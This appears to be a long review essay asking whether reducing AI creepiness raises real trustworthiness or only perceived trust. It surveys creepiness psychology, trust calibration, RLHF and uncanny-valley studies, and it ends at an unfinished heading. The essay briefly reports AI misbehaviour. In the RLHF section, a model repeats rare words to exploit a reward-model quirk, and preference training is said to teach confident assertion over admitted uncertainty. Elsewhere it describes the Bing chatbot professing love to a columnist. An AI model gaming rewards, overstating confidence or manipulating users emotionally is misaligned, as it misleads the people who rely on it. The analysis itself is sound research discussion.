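# Does making AI less creepy make it trustworthy, or only make it seem so?

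## The question and the argument behind it

Creepiness is the unease that comes from uncertainty about whether something is a threat, or what kind of threat it is. In *Laughing is Scary, but Farting is Cute*, Yip, Sobel and colleagues (2019) worked with eleven children aged 7 to 11 to list the features that make technology creepy to children, such as unpredictability and deception. They warned that anyone who wanted to suppress children's fear of a problematic technology could use the same list. For example, a social robot with a charming appearance might give a child a false sense of control if it stays on after the child switches it off. Mcquate (2019) reports the same worry about a false sense of security in *Children describe technology that gives them a sense of ambiguity as 'creepy'*, a University of Washington account of the study. The team published anyway because it wanted parents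 to have the results when they talk with their children about technology.

Adults find some robots, voice assistants and chatbots creepy too. Technology that looks intimidating or unpleasant puts people off using it, according to *Creepy Technology* (2021), which presents a questionnaire for measuring how creepy people find a technology. So developers change their systems until people like them better. The change may remove whatever gave people reason for concern, or it may only make people less concerned. Someone using the system may find it hard to tell which has happened.

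### Trust and trustworthiness

Trust is a user's belief that a system will do what they rely on it for, or their willingness to act on that belief. Trustworthiness is the system's reliability, honesty and good behaviour, whatever anyone believes about it. Jacovi, Marasović, Miller and colleagues (2020), in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, treat trust as an attitude of the person and trustworthiness as a property of the system, and hold that either can exist without the other. They also hold that trust must concern something specific and involve risk. A person may trust a model to be accurate without trusting it to keep a secret, and someone who already knows the answer and loses nothing if the model gets it wrong is not trusting the model.

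Users rarely see trustworthiness directly. They rely on what Liao and Sundar (2022), in *Designing for Responsible Trust in AI Systems*, call trustworthiness cues, which are any information in a system that contributes to a judgment of trust. Published error rates and tidy layouts are both cues. Liao and Sundar cite a survey of 2,500 people about how they judge websites, in which people mentioned the look of the design most often. Surface trustworthiness means the features of a system's manner and appearance that lead people to trust it.

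People's trust in a smartphone can differ widely from its trustworthiness. The children in the 2019 study thought that closing an app ends its access to their information, which is false for many apps. They trust the phone highly on this point even though its trustworthiness is low, because they see the window disappear and it looks as if the app has stopped. If the manufacturer fixed the phone so that closing an app really did end its access, the children's trust would stay the same, since nothing visible would have changed, and their belief would be true only by luck.

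The child lacks calibrated trust, which rises and falls with trustworthiness. The idea comes from the automation researchers Lee and See. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) explains that, in their scheme, people over-rely on a system when their trust exceeds its trustworthiness, and leave a useful system unused when their trust falls short. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) adds that users calibrate their trust over time, raising or lowering it as they use a system repeatedly.

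Jacovi and colleagues state the requirement more sharply. They call trust warranted only if changing the system's real trustworthiness would change the trust. Their example is a polished interface. Teams with large budgets tend to produce both good models and polished interfaces, so a user who judges by polish may often be right. But if the user trusts the system because of its polish, that trust would stay the same even if someone crippled the model. The user would also trust a bad model whose developers had spent their money on the interface instead.

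### Training on human feedback

After its initial training, a language model continues text and makes a poor assistant. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model at this stage. Given the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, an executive order on faith-based organizations and a convention on plant varieties. Developers turn such a model into an assistant through several further kinds of training, together called post-training. Of these, training on human feedback does the most to fit a model's manner to what people like.

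It starts from a model that can already answer questions. People see two answers to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer. In another of Lambert's examples, a user is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One answer tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other first agrees that this sounds stressful, then suggests one quick run-through and some rest. The advice is nearly the same. Someone who picks the gentler answer has rewarded warmth, even if nobody explicitly asked for it. Warmth here means the degree to which a system's words lead users to infer friendly intent.

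Developers collect many such choices and use them to train a second model, the reward model. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out one number, R. The usual link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, a statistical model of paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R(A) − R(B))))

If two answers have equal scores, the predicted chance that a person prefers either one is 50%. A one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring answer to about 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to about 95%. Training adjusts the reward model until it gives high probability to the choices people made. Only the gap between scores matters, so adding ten to every score changes no prediction. A higher score therefore means that people would probably pick that answer over a lower-scoring one, for whatever reason. It does not measure truth or safety,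 though people who value these qualities and can recognise them will raise the scores of true or safe answers.

In the last step the language model produces answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers subtract a penalty so that the model does not wander too far:

training reward = R(answer) − λ × D

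Here D is the KL divergence, which measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those of the model at the start of this step (it is zero when the two models match), and λ sets how heavily this drift counts. The penalty is needed because R is only a proxy for what people want. If training pushes R too hard, the model can learn to give answers that score well but help nobody. Lambert mentions models that repeated rare words because a quirk of the reward model gave extra points for doing so. Staying close to the starting model limits this kind of damage, but it cannot correct a preference that the people making the comparisons really had.

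In supervised fine-tuning, a developer supplies the answer, for instance a cold reply that someone has rewritten in a friendly tone, and the model learns to predict that text piece by piece. The writer can change the tone while keeping the facts fixed. Comparisons only mark one whole answer as better than another, so they push the model away from features of the losing answer, including features that nobody noticed. Interface design leaves the language model alone and changes what surrounds it, such as the voice, the face or the shape of the robot. Any of these methods can make a system less creepy, but a result about robot faces, or about a model fine-tuned on friendly rewrites, may not hold for training on ratings.

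Human ratings are only one influence on current models. Lambert describes training on human feedback as one component of post-training, alongside reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. AI models now also supply many of the preference judgments, partly because a judgment from a strong AI model costs less than a cent, while one from a human costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten. Some developers have the AI judge apply written principles, which may include truthfulness. Other training may therefore strengthen or offset the effects of human ratings before a model is released.

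### The argument in five premises

The case for thinking that a less creepy AI only seems more trustworthy runs as follows.

1. Creepiness responds to identifiable cues.
2. Some of those cues carry information about the system.
3. Training on human feedback removes cues that people dislike.
4. It does so without repairing what the cues indicated.
5. Users therefore trust the system more than they should.

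Suppose a chatbot's phrasing turns strange whenever a question lies outside what it knows. The strangeness unsettles users, but it also shows them which answers to check. The chatbot is then trained on people's choices between pairs of answers, and because they choose the smoother wording, its phrasing becomes smooth everywhere. If it knows no more about those questions than it did before, it still makes the same errors, and users can no longer tell from the phrasing which answers to check.

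Others have already defended parts of this argument. Dahlgren Lindström, Methnani and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment through Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, object that feedback training makes models more user-friendly but risks deceiving people about what they are dealing with. They argue that even a chatbot's "I'm sorry" implies an inner life that current models lack, and that users may misplace their trust as a result. Their critique is conceptual and reports no experiment. *The Polite Liar* (2025) attributes the problem to the comparison step, arguing that people mark down answers that admit uncertainty and so teach models to make assertions instead.

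The imaginary chatbot was designed to make the argument work, and real systems may differ from it. The argument requires training to remove the cues that carry information, but training could remove harmless oddities and leave those cues in place. People also dislike answers for reasons other than creepiness. In an ordinary comparison they choose the better answer, not the less creepy one, so training affects creepiness only as far as creepiness affects what people prefer.

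Much also depends on whether the people who compare answers can spot mistakes. If they can, their comparisons will reward correct answers as well as a pleasant manner, and the defect may disappear along with the sign of it. The last step of the argument also needs a baseline. An increase in trust doesn't show that users trust the system too much, because they may have started with less trust than it deserved.

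### The rival view

The rival view takes that low starting point as the normal case and holds that creepiness is mostly a false alarm. People feel it because a technology is new or oddly shaped, or because nobody has settled how to behave around it, and none of this has much to do with whether the technology will hurt them. Yip and colleagues summarise a theory of this sort by the legal scholars Tene and Polonetsky, in which creepy technologies press against social norms or arrive before any norms exist, but need not be unlawful, harmful or collecting too much data. Yip and colleagues also use the word "technopanic", which the researcher Alice Marwick uses for moral panic about new technology. If the feeling comes from unfamiliarity, people can miss real dangers as easily as they imagine false ones, and the children in the 2019 study did not object to a cuddly toy with a microphone and an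 internet connection.

If this is right, a creepy system gets less trust than it deserves, and a developer who makes it pleasant is correcting a mistake. The correction matters because distrust can also do harm. Someone who ignores a medical chatbot's sound advice to see a doctor because the chatbot unsettles them is worse off. Jacovi and colleagues count this kind of disuse as a failure of trust, just as they do misuse.

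Defenders of the rival view can also dispute what post-training does. The model that drifted from George W. Bush to plant varieties would unnerve many users. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through post-training, answers the same prompt with two plain sentences about Bush and his terms in office. In that case the unsettling behaviour was itself the defect, so both went away together. Lambert thinks it is wrong to regard post-training as "just for vibes", and cites a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI whose average benchmark score rose from 35 to 48 through changes to its post-training. Human ratings may account for only some of that gain, which came from post-training as a whole. Still, the gain is a reason to doubt that making a model more agreeable must leave its competence unchanged.

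The rival view, that creepy systems are mostly harmless, is compatible with the argument that the creepiness of some is a fair warning. The dispute is over how often the feeling is right, and whether training removes the false alarms or the true ones.

Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring users' trust in a model, making the model better or worse, and then measuring their trust again. Running this procedure on a creepy version and a pleasant version of the same system could separate the two positions. If the five premises hold, users of the creepy version will trust the model less when it gets worse, while the trust of users of the pleasant version will change little. If creepiness is a false alarm, users of the creepy version will distrust the model whether it is good or bad, so making the system pleasant will not remove a warning they could have used.

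## Unclear intentions and unpredictable behaviour

Developers can deliberately make a system less creepy only if something specific about it causes the creepiness. Psychologists first looked for such causes in people. In *On the nature of creepiness*, McAndrew and Koehnke (2016) argued that creepiness differs from ordinary fear because the threat is uncertain. A mugger who points a gun and demands money is terrifying, but few people would call him creepy, because the victim knows what the danger is. When a stranger stands too close and laughs at odd moments, the person he is talking to cannot tell whether he is harmless or whether to leave.

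They suggest an evolutionary reason for the feeling. Someone who hears a noise in a dark alley is wise to assume a person is there, because a false alarm over a stray cat does little harm, while missing an attacker may do a lot. On their account, creepiness similarly keeps people watchful while the facts are unclear. It is unpleasant partly because running away from someone who has done nothing threatening seems rude, but staying may be dangerous. If this is right, the feeling will often be a false alarm even when it works as it should.

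### What people believe about creepy people

McAndrew and Koehnke tested the idea with an online survey of 1,341 people, about three-quarters of them women, recruited mainly through Facebook, college e-mails and a psychology website. Respondents imagined that a friend whose judgment they trusted had just met someone creepy. They rated how likely that person was to show each of 44 behaviours and physical features, from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely). Watching the friend before approaching scored highest, at 4.55. Frequent touching averaged 4.24, and steering the conversation towards sex 4.16. Greasy hair, one of the physical features, averaged 3.90. In a separate list of occupations, respondents rated clowns the creepiest, just ahead of taxidermists.

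Survey respondents also rated how far they agreed with statements about creepy people, again from 1 to 5. On average, they agreed that they feel uncomfortable because they cannot predict how the person will behave (4.33, far above the neutral 3). Their average agreement that they usually think they understand a creepy person's intentions was 2.96, which is not statistically distinguishable from neutral.

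McAndrew and Koehnke count both results as support, and take the average of 2.96 to mean that understanding someone's intentions makes that person less creepy. The average does not show this, because respondents should have disagreed with the statement if creepy people's intentions were typically unclear, and on average they neither agreed nor disagreed. The researchers also did not ask respondents to compare a creepy person whose intentions they understood with one whose intentions they did not.

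Answers to another statement may explain the middling average. Respondents leaned towards thinking that a creepy person has a sexual interest in them (3.39 overall, 3.51 among women and 2.99 among men). Someone who thinks this has a fairly definite idea of what the person wants, but may still have no idea what he will do about it. The survey therefore supports linking creepiness to unpredictable behaviour more than to unclear intentions. Respondents who agreed that a creepy person is hiding something also tended to agree that he is unpredictable, which is some evidence for a link with unclear intentions, but the researchers merged those answers into a general fearfulness score and gave no separate average for hiding.

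All of this is opinion about an imaginary encounter. The statement that scored 4.33 also gives a cause for the feeling, so anyone who agrees that creepy people make them uncomfortable is nudged into agreeing about why. The score reflects a widely shared belief about creepiness, which could be mistaken.

McAndrew, Doriscar and Schmidt (2024), in *Explorations in Creepiness*, tested whether people who tolerate uncertainty badly find things creepier, as they should if uncertainty produces the feeling. They gave 278 people questionnaires on their tolerance for ambiguity and on how often they have "not just right" experiences, the nagging sense that something is off. The participants then rated 25 images, of which 12 were ordinary and 13 were ones the researchers had judged beforehand to be creepy or confusing. People with less tolerance for ambiguity found those 13 images creepier and spent less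 time looking at them, and so did people prone to "not just right" experiences.

The result fits the theory, but it is only a correlation between traits and ratings. The researchers did not vary the ambiguity of a single image, so a general dislike of odd pictures would produce the same pattern. The viewing times are also slight evidence against the idea that creepiness keeps people watchful, since the people most prone to feeling creeped out looked away sooner. Perhaps they did so only because it is safe to look away from a picture, whereas it may not be safe to turn one's back on a strange man.

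### Minds that are hard to read

Kjeldgaard-Christiansen and the horror scholar Mathias Clasen proposed in 2023 that creepiness requires uncertainty about a mind. On their view, people feel it when they cannot work out what another being is thinking, and the being therefore seems threateningly unpredictable. In *What Is Creepiness, and What Makes ChatGPT Creepy?*, Kjeldgaard-Christiansen (2024) gives two examples of uncertain threats that are worrying but not creepy, a footbridge that may not be safe and a stranger whose cough may be infectious. The stranger would be creepy if he coughed uncaringly into other people's faces, because onlookers would wonder what he was thinking and what he might do next.

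This explanation makes unclear intentions the cause and apparent unpredictability the effect. It accounts for the footbridge, which has no mind. But it is hard to refute, because if an imagined mind is enough, a defender can make almost any creepy thing fit. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen explains creepy graveyards by saying that people imagine ghosts there, and creepy wind by its likeness to human wailing. His disagreement with McAndrew and Koehnke may be smaller than it looks, since they conclude by writing about threats "from others" and wanted to study haunted houses next to find out whether the response is specifically social.

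Chatbots are an obvious case for the theory, because users may be unsure whether they have minds. In February 2023 the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose described a long conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, said it loved him and insisted that he was unhappy in his marriage. Roose knew that the program was only predicting suitable text, but he still had trouble sleeping. Kjeldgaard-Christiansen thinks such exchanges are creepy because they hint at motives that the user can neither confirm nor rule out. He also quotes a participant in a 2019 study by Shank and colleagues, whose boyfriend's phone said "and you thought I wasn't listening" while the couple were on the sofa one evening. The participant could have been worried about the phone itself or about someone using it to listen.

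He expects ChatGPT to seem less creepy as OpenAI restricts what the chatbot says about its own feelings and opinions. If he is right, a developer can remove this cue by changing how a chatbot describes itself, even if nothing else about it changes. However, his evidence is a set of published anecdotes, which people select for being striking.

### Children's reactions to machines

Yip and colleagues studied technology closer to everyday machines, holding four design sessions with the eleven children over six months. In the first, the children built a creepy technology that people would still want to buy. They then stood along a three-metre line between "creepy" and "not creepy" as they heard about imaginary devices and, in a later session, saw real ones. In the last session they built something trustworthy, and eight gave interviews afterwards. The researchers sorted the children's remarks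 into themes and identified five cues: deception, lack of control, mimicry, ominous appearance and unpredictability. These cues made the children fear that a machine would hurt them or come between them and their parents.

The researchers classed an example from Daniel, aged ten, as deception. A voice assistant would call his mother when he told it to, but when he asked whether it would kill him in his sleep, it replied that it could not answer that. Daniel wanted it to say no. An adult would probably assume that the software had no reply ready for such an odd question, but to Daniel the response left the possibility open. A developer could make the assistant less creepy in this case by adding one line of dialogue that truthfully reassures him.

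Unclear intentions also seem to explain the contrast in the paper's title. The children found it creepy when a device laughed, especially at night, but didn't mind when one farted. Daniel explained that laughter is like speaking. A person may laugh out of friendliness or cruelty, so a machine's laugh leaves the listener unsure what was meant by it. Yip and colleagues discuss laughter under unpredictability, but either noise could come without warning, and only the laugh might have a motive behind it.

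Children also cared about having control over a device. Seven-year-old Kenshin disliked the thought of Amazon's Alexa interrupting a conversation as if it had a brain, while eight-year-old Alejandro did not mind the researchers' recording device because he could delete its recordings. Mimicry was creepy mostly when it imitated people close to the child. Alejandro would accept a machine with Barack Obama's voice, but not one with his parents' voices. Parents also influenced what children saw as a warning sign. Most of the children were not worried about laptops, but Raymond, whose family covered their laptop cameras, worried about robbers and hackers watching him.

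The study cannot show how common these reactions are, because its eleven participants were children who knew one another well, lived in one region and had spent up to four years in a design group. It also cannot confirm that creepiness is about ambiguity, because the researchers used ambiguity to decide what to call creepy. The children sometimes used "scary" and "creepy" interchangeably, and the researchers, following the definition from the 2016 survey, recorded "scary" as "creepy" wherever a child was describing an ambiguous threat. The study is still useful for the particular features the children named.

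### A questionnaire for creepy technology

The questionnaire in *Creepy Technology*, the Perceived Creepiness of Technology Scale, has eight statements in three parts. Its makers drew on ten focus groups and earlier research, including the work with children. They then had 209 people use 61 candidate statements to rate unusual prototypes, such as electronics worn on the skin, and kept the eight statements that worked best together.

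Respondents rate each statement from 1 to 7, and higher scores mean more creepiness. Only two statements are about malice, so scorers multiply their sum by 1.5 to give each part of the scale the same range, 3 to 21. The total runs from 9 to 63. To check the scale, its makers randomly assigned 100 people to watch one of two videos. In one, a person logged in to a computer by typing a password, and in the other, by wearing a headset that supposedly recognised them by their brain waves.

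| Part of the scale | What its statements cover | Keyboard | Brain waves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implied malice | Whether the designer had immoral intentions; whether the design is unethical | 7.7 | 9.7 |
| Undesirability | Whether others would laugh at the user in public; unease at wearing it in public; whether it looks bizarre | 7.5 | 14.8 |
| Unpredictability | Whether it looks as expected; whether the respondent knows its purpose; whether that purpose is clear | 7.0 | 10.6 |
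| Whole scale | | 22.2 | 35.1 |

This experiment shows that the scale can distinguish a strange headset from a keyboard. The headset was unfamiliar, sat on the user's head and appeared to read the user's mind, so the experiment does not show which of these made it creepier. More than half of the thirteen-point gap between the two devices comes from undesirability, and only about two points come from implied malice.

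Undesirability also suits chatbots worst, because people don't wear them, and someone typing to one in public looks like anyone else using a phone. The statements on unpredictability fit poorly too. They are mostly about whether people know what a device is for, and a chatbot with an obvious purpose can still give erratic answers. Suppose a user is convinced that a chatbot's designers are immoral, but knows what it is for and isn't embarrassed to use it. With the highest possible score for malice and the lowest for everything else, the total is 21 + 3 + 3 = 27, well below the average for the headset. A developer could also lower a device's score by making it less embarrassing to wear, even if users still suspected the company.

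Scores on the scale correlated only weakly with general trust in technology (−0.22). Its makers had hoped for this, because a strong correlation would have suggested that the scale measured how suspicious respondents were and not how creepy the device was. But general trust in technology is a trait of a person, so this correlation doesn't show whether people who find a device creepy trust that device less. Creepiness correlated more strongly with a lower intention to use the device (−0.42), and hardly at all with how useful people thought it was (0.03). These are all correlations between questionnaire answers about first impressions. The scale's makers do not know how well it works once people have used a technology for months, as many people have with chatbots.

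A system can also act against its user's wishes without being creepy. Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, imagine an assistant that answers a teacher's e-mail. When a student asks for a thesis extension after a family emergency, the assistant politely refuses because the teacher has refused such requests before, but this time the teacher would have agreed. The assistant made this mistake while behaving consistently and without malice. Hegemann and colleagues argue that an agent may steadily pursue outcomes its user objects to without the user finding it creepy. This point is conceptual, but it follows because creepiness depends on uncertainty, and people have little uncertainty about a harm they can foresee.

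### Kinds of unpredictability

People may fail to predict a system because they have seen too little of it or because the system itself behaves randomly. In *Perceived System Predictability*, Schuff, Adel and Vu (2026) call the first epistemic uncertainty and the second aleatory uncertainty. Experience reduces only epistemic uncertainty, since a person may understand a die perfectly and still not know how it will land. They built a six-item questionnaire around this difference, and it also covers what they call effective predictability, the user's overall sense of being able to tell what the system will do.

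A new user cannot predict how a chatbot will handle a medical question, but may learn to by asking a few. If the chatbot answers the same question differently every time, the user will learn only to expect variety. Familiarity could therefore relieve unease that comes from inexperience, even if the system does not change. Unease about randomness would persist unless the developer made the system more consistent or users stopped noticing the variation.

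Users can fail to notice that a program is hard to predict, as an experiment by Schuff and colleagues shows. They used a simple program that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative by adding up scores for the words. The 200 participants studied 20 labelled examples, predicted the program's labels for new sentences, and then rated how predictable it seemed. For 50 of them, the researchers had added random noise to the word scores. The noise made people's predictions less accurate, but they did not rate the program as any less predictable. There were only 25 people at each level of noise, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

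Some participants saw each verdict explained by a heat map highlighting the words behind it, while others saw the same information as a bar chart. The heat maps made people feel better able to predict the program, but the form of explanation made no detectable difference to how well they predicted it. Schuff and colleagues suspect that people mistook their own opinion of a review for knowledge of how the program worked. In an earlier study with another 200 people, the program sorted coloured shapes into two arbitrary classes, so participants had no opinions to rely on. In that study, the program's actual predictability did affect how predictable it felt. Even so, people barely distinguished between the kinds of unpredictability, since their scores on the three parts of the questionnaire correlated at about 0.9.

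The experiment did not measure creepiness. But if creepiness depends on how unpredictable a system seems, a developer might reduce it with a more satisfying explanation without making the behaviour any less erratic. Users might also feel no unease at a chatbot's inconsistency on topics where they already have views. People who felt the program was more predictable also tended to trust it more (a correlation of 0.56), although this too is an association between questionnaire answers. After the researchers accounted for other factors, people who trusted the program more were worse at predicting it.

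Some unpredictability can be welcome. While developing the questionnaire, Schuff and colleagues asked people about AI. One person wanted it to be "just unpredictable enough" and saw little point in a system that was too predictable.

### Experiments that change what a machine does

In *Belief-Aware Influence and Trust (BAIT)*, Mun, Golchoubian and colleagues (2026) directly varied a machine's predictability. Thirty people used a driving simulator in which an automated car tried to merge into their lane, 20 times in a row under each of three control programs. One program made the car's movements easy to read and let it give way. Another made it hard for drivers to tell whether the car would yield, so that they would not learn to push past it. The third switched between the two.

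On a seven-point scale, median ratings for comfort and for trust that the car would behave safely were both 5 with the readable car and 2 with the unpredictable one. The median rating for feeling tense or uneasy rose from 3 to 5. The switching car fell between the two on comfort (4) and trust (3), but made people as uneasy as the unpredictable one. Every participant drove against all three cars in a balanced order, so differences between drivers cannot explain the result.

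The unpredictable car was also more assertive, which might explain the unease. A driver may dislike a car that forces its way in, even if it clearly signals the move. Mun and colleagues tested a car that was both readable and assertive, but only in a computer simulation without human participants. They also measured unease, not creepiness. Some of that unease was presumably ordinary fear of a collision, which is closer to the fear of a mugger than to the discomfort of sitting beside an odd stranger.

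Kenshin's complaint about Alexa interrupting raises the question of who takes the initiative. In the first study of *Proactive AI Adoption can be Threatening* (2025), some participants read that they had asked ChatGPT for help with ideas for a project meeting, and others read that ChatGPT had interrupted their work to offer it. Two more groups read the same stories with a colleague called Taylor instead of ChatGPT. Comparing the four groups can distinguish a dislike of unsolicited help in general from a dislike of unsolicited help from a machine. But the threat in the title need not be creepiness, since an unsolicited offer can also hurt by implying that the person could not manage alone.

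Building a machine to be creepy is difficult. *It Almost Wanted to Hurt Someone* (Turner, Vanderschantz and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot called Spike, a dark blue column about 93 centimetres tall with spikes on its head. It stopped at random, zigzagged and twitched its eyes. The 104 participants, most of them teenagers, gave it an average disturbance rating of 3.40, below the scale's midpoint of 4, though individual ratings ranged from 1 to 7. When asked to describe Spike in three words each, they used "creepy" only 6 times in 435 words, compared with 28 times for "angry", 18 for "scary" and 16 for "cool".

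There was no calmer robot for comparison, so we can't tell what the erratic movement contributed. The popularity of "angry" is suggestive. Spike's face looked annoyed whenever the robot bumped into something, and when a robot looks angry, people can read its mood. If creepiness requires uncertainty, such a robot should be scary rather than creepy. Turner and colleagues treat "angry" and "scary" as synonyms of "creepy", which blurs the distinction between a clear threat and an unclear one.

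None of these experiments changed a machine's apparent intentions while keeping its behaviour equally predictable, so the evidence that unclear intentions make machines creepy still comes from interviews, anecdotes and survey answers. Daniel's question suggests a test. One group of children could use a voice assistant that always answers it with a plain no, and another group could use an otherwise identical assistant that always declines to answer. If the second group still found its assistant creepier after hearing the reply several times, unpredictable behaviour could not be the reason, because both assistants would be perfectly consistent.

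## Almost human: mismatch in looks, voice and mind

A machine can unsettle people just by looking almost human. In 1970 the Japanese roboticist Masahiro Mori proposed that people like robots more as the robots look more human, until they look almost human and liking turns to revulsion. He thought people would like them again only if the likeness became close to perfect. Mori plotted liking against human-likeness and called the dip in the curve the uncanny valley. Researchers use the word "eeriness" for the unease people feel toward robots in the valley.

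Mori's curve was hypothetical, and it is unclear exactly what its vertical axis measures. He labelled it *shinwakan*, an unusual Japanese word whose translations include affinity, familiarity and likability. A vacuum cleaner is familiar without being especially likable, so researchers who chose different translations were not always testing the same claim.

### How to show that there is a valley

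Alipour, Hartmann and Alimardani (2025), in *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?*, reviewed 53 studies and drew on two earlier reviews to set out what a study must do to demonstrate the uncanny valley effect. The study's robots or faces must range from clearly artificial to human, with at least three levels according to one of the earlier reviews and at least five according to the other. People must rate how human each one looks, because the researchers' own ordering could be wrong. They must also rate eeriness directly, since people can dislike a robot without finding it eerie. The ratings must dip somewhere in the more human half of the range, rather than follow a straight line.

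If people find a waxy android eerier than a toy robot, the result fits both Mori's curve and the simpler idea that people dislike robots more the more human they look. To favour Mori's curve, a researcher would need a third figure that looks more human than the android but that people find less eerie. The simpler idea has some support. In a 2025 doctoral thesis, Ratajczyk analysed 220,000 YouTube comments about robots and found that they were more negative about robots that looked more human overall. Only facial features had a curved relationship with how people felt.

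The criteria also rule out a circular argument, in which a researcher places a robot in the valley because it is eerie and then cites it as evidence that the valley exists. Some of Mori's own examples are questionable by these criteria. A corpse is nearly human and certainly eerie, but people may recoil from it because it is dead.

Alipour and colleagues count Mathur and Reichling's study of robot faces among those that meet all the core criteria. The study used 80 faces from internet searches, ranging from very mechanical to very human, and found a dip in how much people liked them. Statistical pooling of the published experiments also confirms an effect of some kind, but individual studies often fail to find it, and researchers still dispute its cause.

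### Why a near miss is unsettling

According to Mori, a face is eerie when some of its features look human and others do not, as when real eyes are set in computer-animated skin. An older explanation, from the psychiatrist Ernst Jentsch in 1906, is that eeriness comes from uncertainty about what kind of thing one is looking at. Inconsistency and uncertainty can occur separately. A face that is equally semi-realistic in every feature may be hard to classify even though its features match, and a face with mismatched features may be obviously fake.

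MacDorman and Chattopadhyay (2016), in *Reducing consistency in human realism increases the uncanny valley effect*, tested the two explanations against each other. Their 548 participants classified and rated humans, animals and objects that ranged from computer-animated to real, including some that mixed computer-animated and real features. Inconsistent features made the humans and animals eerier, but not the objects. The images people found hardest to classify were not the eeriest. Mathur and Reichling similarly found that people took longest to classify the faces deepest in the valley, but that this confusion did not account for their dislike.

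Defenders of the older explanation have since revised it. *The Uncanny Valley Phenomenon* (Yamada and Sasaki, 2025) discusses experiments with abstract figures that led Sasaki and colleagues to attribute the uncanny feeling to a failure to categorise something, rather than to difficulty in categorising it. A person who hesitates over whether a face is a photograph or a drawing will usually settle on one, which isn't possible when a thing fits no category they know. If this is right, it could matter for chatbots, since a user may know that a chatbot is a program and still have no category for a program that consoles people.

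Waxy skin or a fixed stare may also set off an instinct to avoid infection, or remind people that they will die. The instinct would be useful around sick people, but robots are not contagious, so the alarm would always be false. The infection explanation also does little to explain unease about chatbots, which have no skin.

In *Creepy cats and strange high houses*, Diel and MacDorman (2021) compared nine families of theory in one experiment, in which 136 people rated ten kinds of images for eeriness and coldness. Configural processing did best, correctly predicting eight of the nine significant effects. It holds that people are so practised at reading the size and spacing of features, especially in faces, that they notice very small errors. The count is only a rough guide to which theory is best, because a theory that makes more predictions has more chances to be right.

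Voices can clash with looks too. Mitchell and colleagues found in 2011 that a robot was eerier with a human voice than with a synthetic one, while the reverse was true for a human. The eeriness therefore probably came from the mismatch rather than from either voice alone.

This kind of eeriness overlaps with creepiness, but people can feel it without being unsure whether they are in danger. A theme park visitor may find an animated figure's face eerie while knowing that the figure is bolted to the floor. The feeling is also little evidence of how well the machine works, since a robot with badly spaced eyes may still have excellent software.

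### Machines that seem to feel

Gray and Wegner (2012), in *Feeling robots and human zombies*, argued instead that human-looking robots are unnerving because their looks lead people to think they can feel. They distinguished two mental capacities, experience (feeling and sensing) and agency (planning and acting). People are used to machines that do things, but don't expect them to have feelings such as fear.

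In the first of three experiments, about 120 people watched a twelve-second video of Kaspar, a child-like robot, filmed either from the front or from behind, where only its wiring was visible. On a scale from 1 to 5, unease averaged 1.77 for the face and 1.32 for the wiring. People who saw the face also thought the robot more capable of pain and fear, but no more capable of planning. The experiment could not reveal an uncanny valley because it had only one human-looking robot and one comparison, a limitation that Alipour and colleagues criticise.

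In the second experiment, which used no robot, 45 people read about a supercomputer called the Delta-Cray. Some read that it was an ordinary computer with much more power, others that it could plan ahead and act independently, and others that it could feel hunger, fear and other emotions. The computer that could feel scored 3.27 for unease, against 1.22 for the ordinary one and 1.36 for the one that could plan. In the third experiment, 44 people read about a man, and unease was highest for a man who could feel nothing, at 2.88, against 1.88 for a normal man and 1.98 for one who could not plan. Gray and Wegner concluded that people are uneasy when something violates their expectations about whether it can feel, and suggested that a chatbot that conveys emotions might therefore unnerve its users.

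The low score for the planning computer is surprising if unease is a response to possible threats, because a powerful machine that carries out its own plans seems at least as dangerous as one that gets hungry. But the readers were mostly students in about 2012, who may have thought of a computer that acted independently as a better computer. The experiment also does not completely separate feeling from unpredictability, since a machine that feels fear might have reasons to act that its owners cannot foresee.

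The effect is also weaker when people can see the machine. Describing a computer as having feelings raised unease by about two points, while Kaspar's face, shown on video, raised it by less than half a point. The comparison is rough because readers were told that the computer had feelings, while viewers had to infer Kaspar's. Chatbot users are more like the viewers, since they have to infer feelings from words that suggest emotion, and they often see a disclaimer as well.

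The psychologist Shensheng Wang raises a simpler objection in Emory Magazine's *Uncanny Robots*, which is that people name their cars and see faces in clouds without getting an uncanny feeling. Gray and Wegner had anticipated this by distinguishing loose talk from belief. A driver who calls a car moody doesn't believe it has moods, and would be unnerved to learn that it did.

Wang and his colleagues then showed people pictures of humans, androids and more mechanical robots, and found that androids seemed less alive the longer people looked, according to Neuroscience News' *Why Human-Like Robots Elicit Uncanny Feelings*. This suggests that people first take an android for a living thing and then change their minds. The eeriness could come when they stop seeing a mind there. There is also some evidence that monkeys dislike nearly realistic monkey faces, which led Gray and Wegner to concede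 that beliefs about minds cannot fully explain the eeriness.

The best evidence that such beliefs matter comes from an experiment in which the characters looked the same to every participant. In *Venturing into the uncanny valley of mind*, Stein and Ohler (2017) showed 92 people the same recorded scene through virtual reality headsets. ZME Science reports that two characters, a man and a woman, had an emotional and sympathetic conversation in a virtual plaza. Four cover stories led participants to believe that either people or a computer controlled the characters, and that the conversation was either scripted or spontaneous.

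The characters seemed eeriest to participants who thought they were watching a computer speak for itself. The groups did not differ significantly in how human or attractive the characters looked to them, so a mismatch in appearance cannot explain the result. Stein and Ohler think that people regard empathy as distinctively human and feel threatened when a machine appears to have it. If so, the unease has more to do with people's own standing than with anything the machine might do to them.

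But a spontaneous computer is also harder to predict than a scripted one, and the experiment does not separate the effect of its apparent feelings from that of its freedom to say anything. Each cover story was given to only about 23 people, and they watched two characters sympathise with each other rather than having a machine sympathise with them.

### Is there eeriness in text alone?

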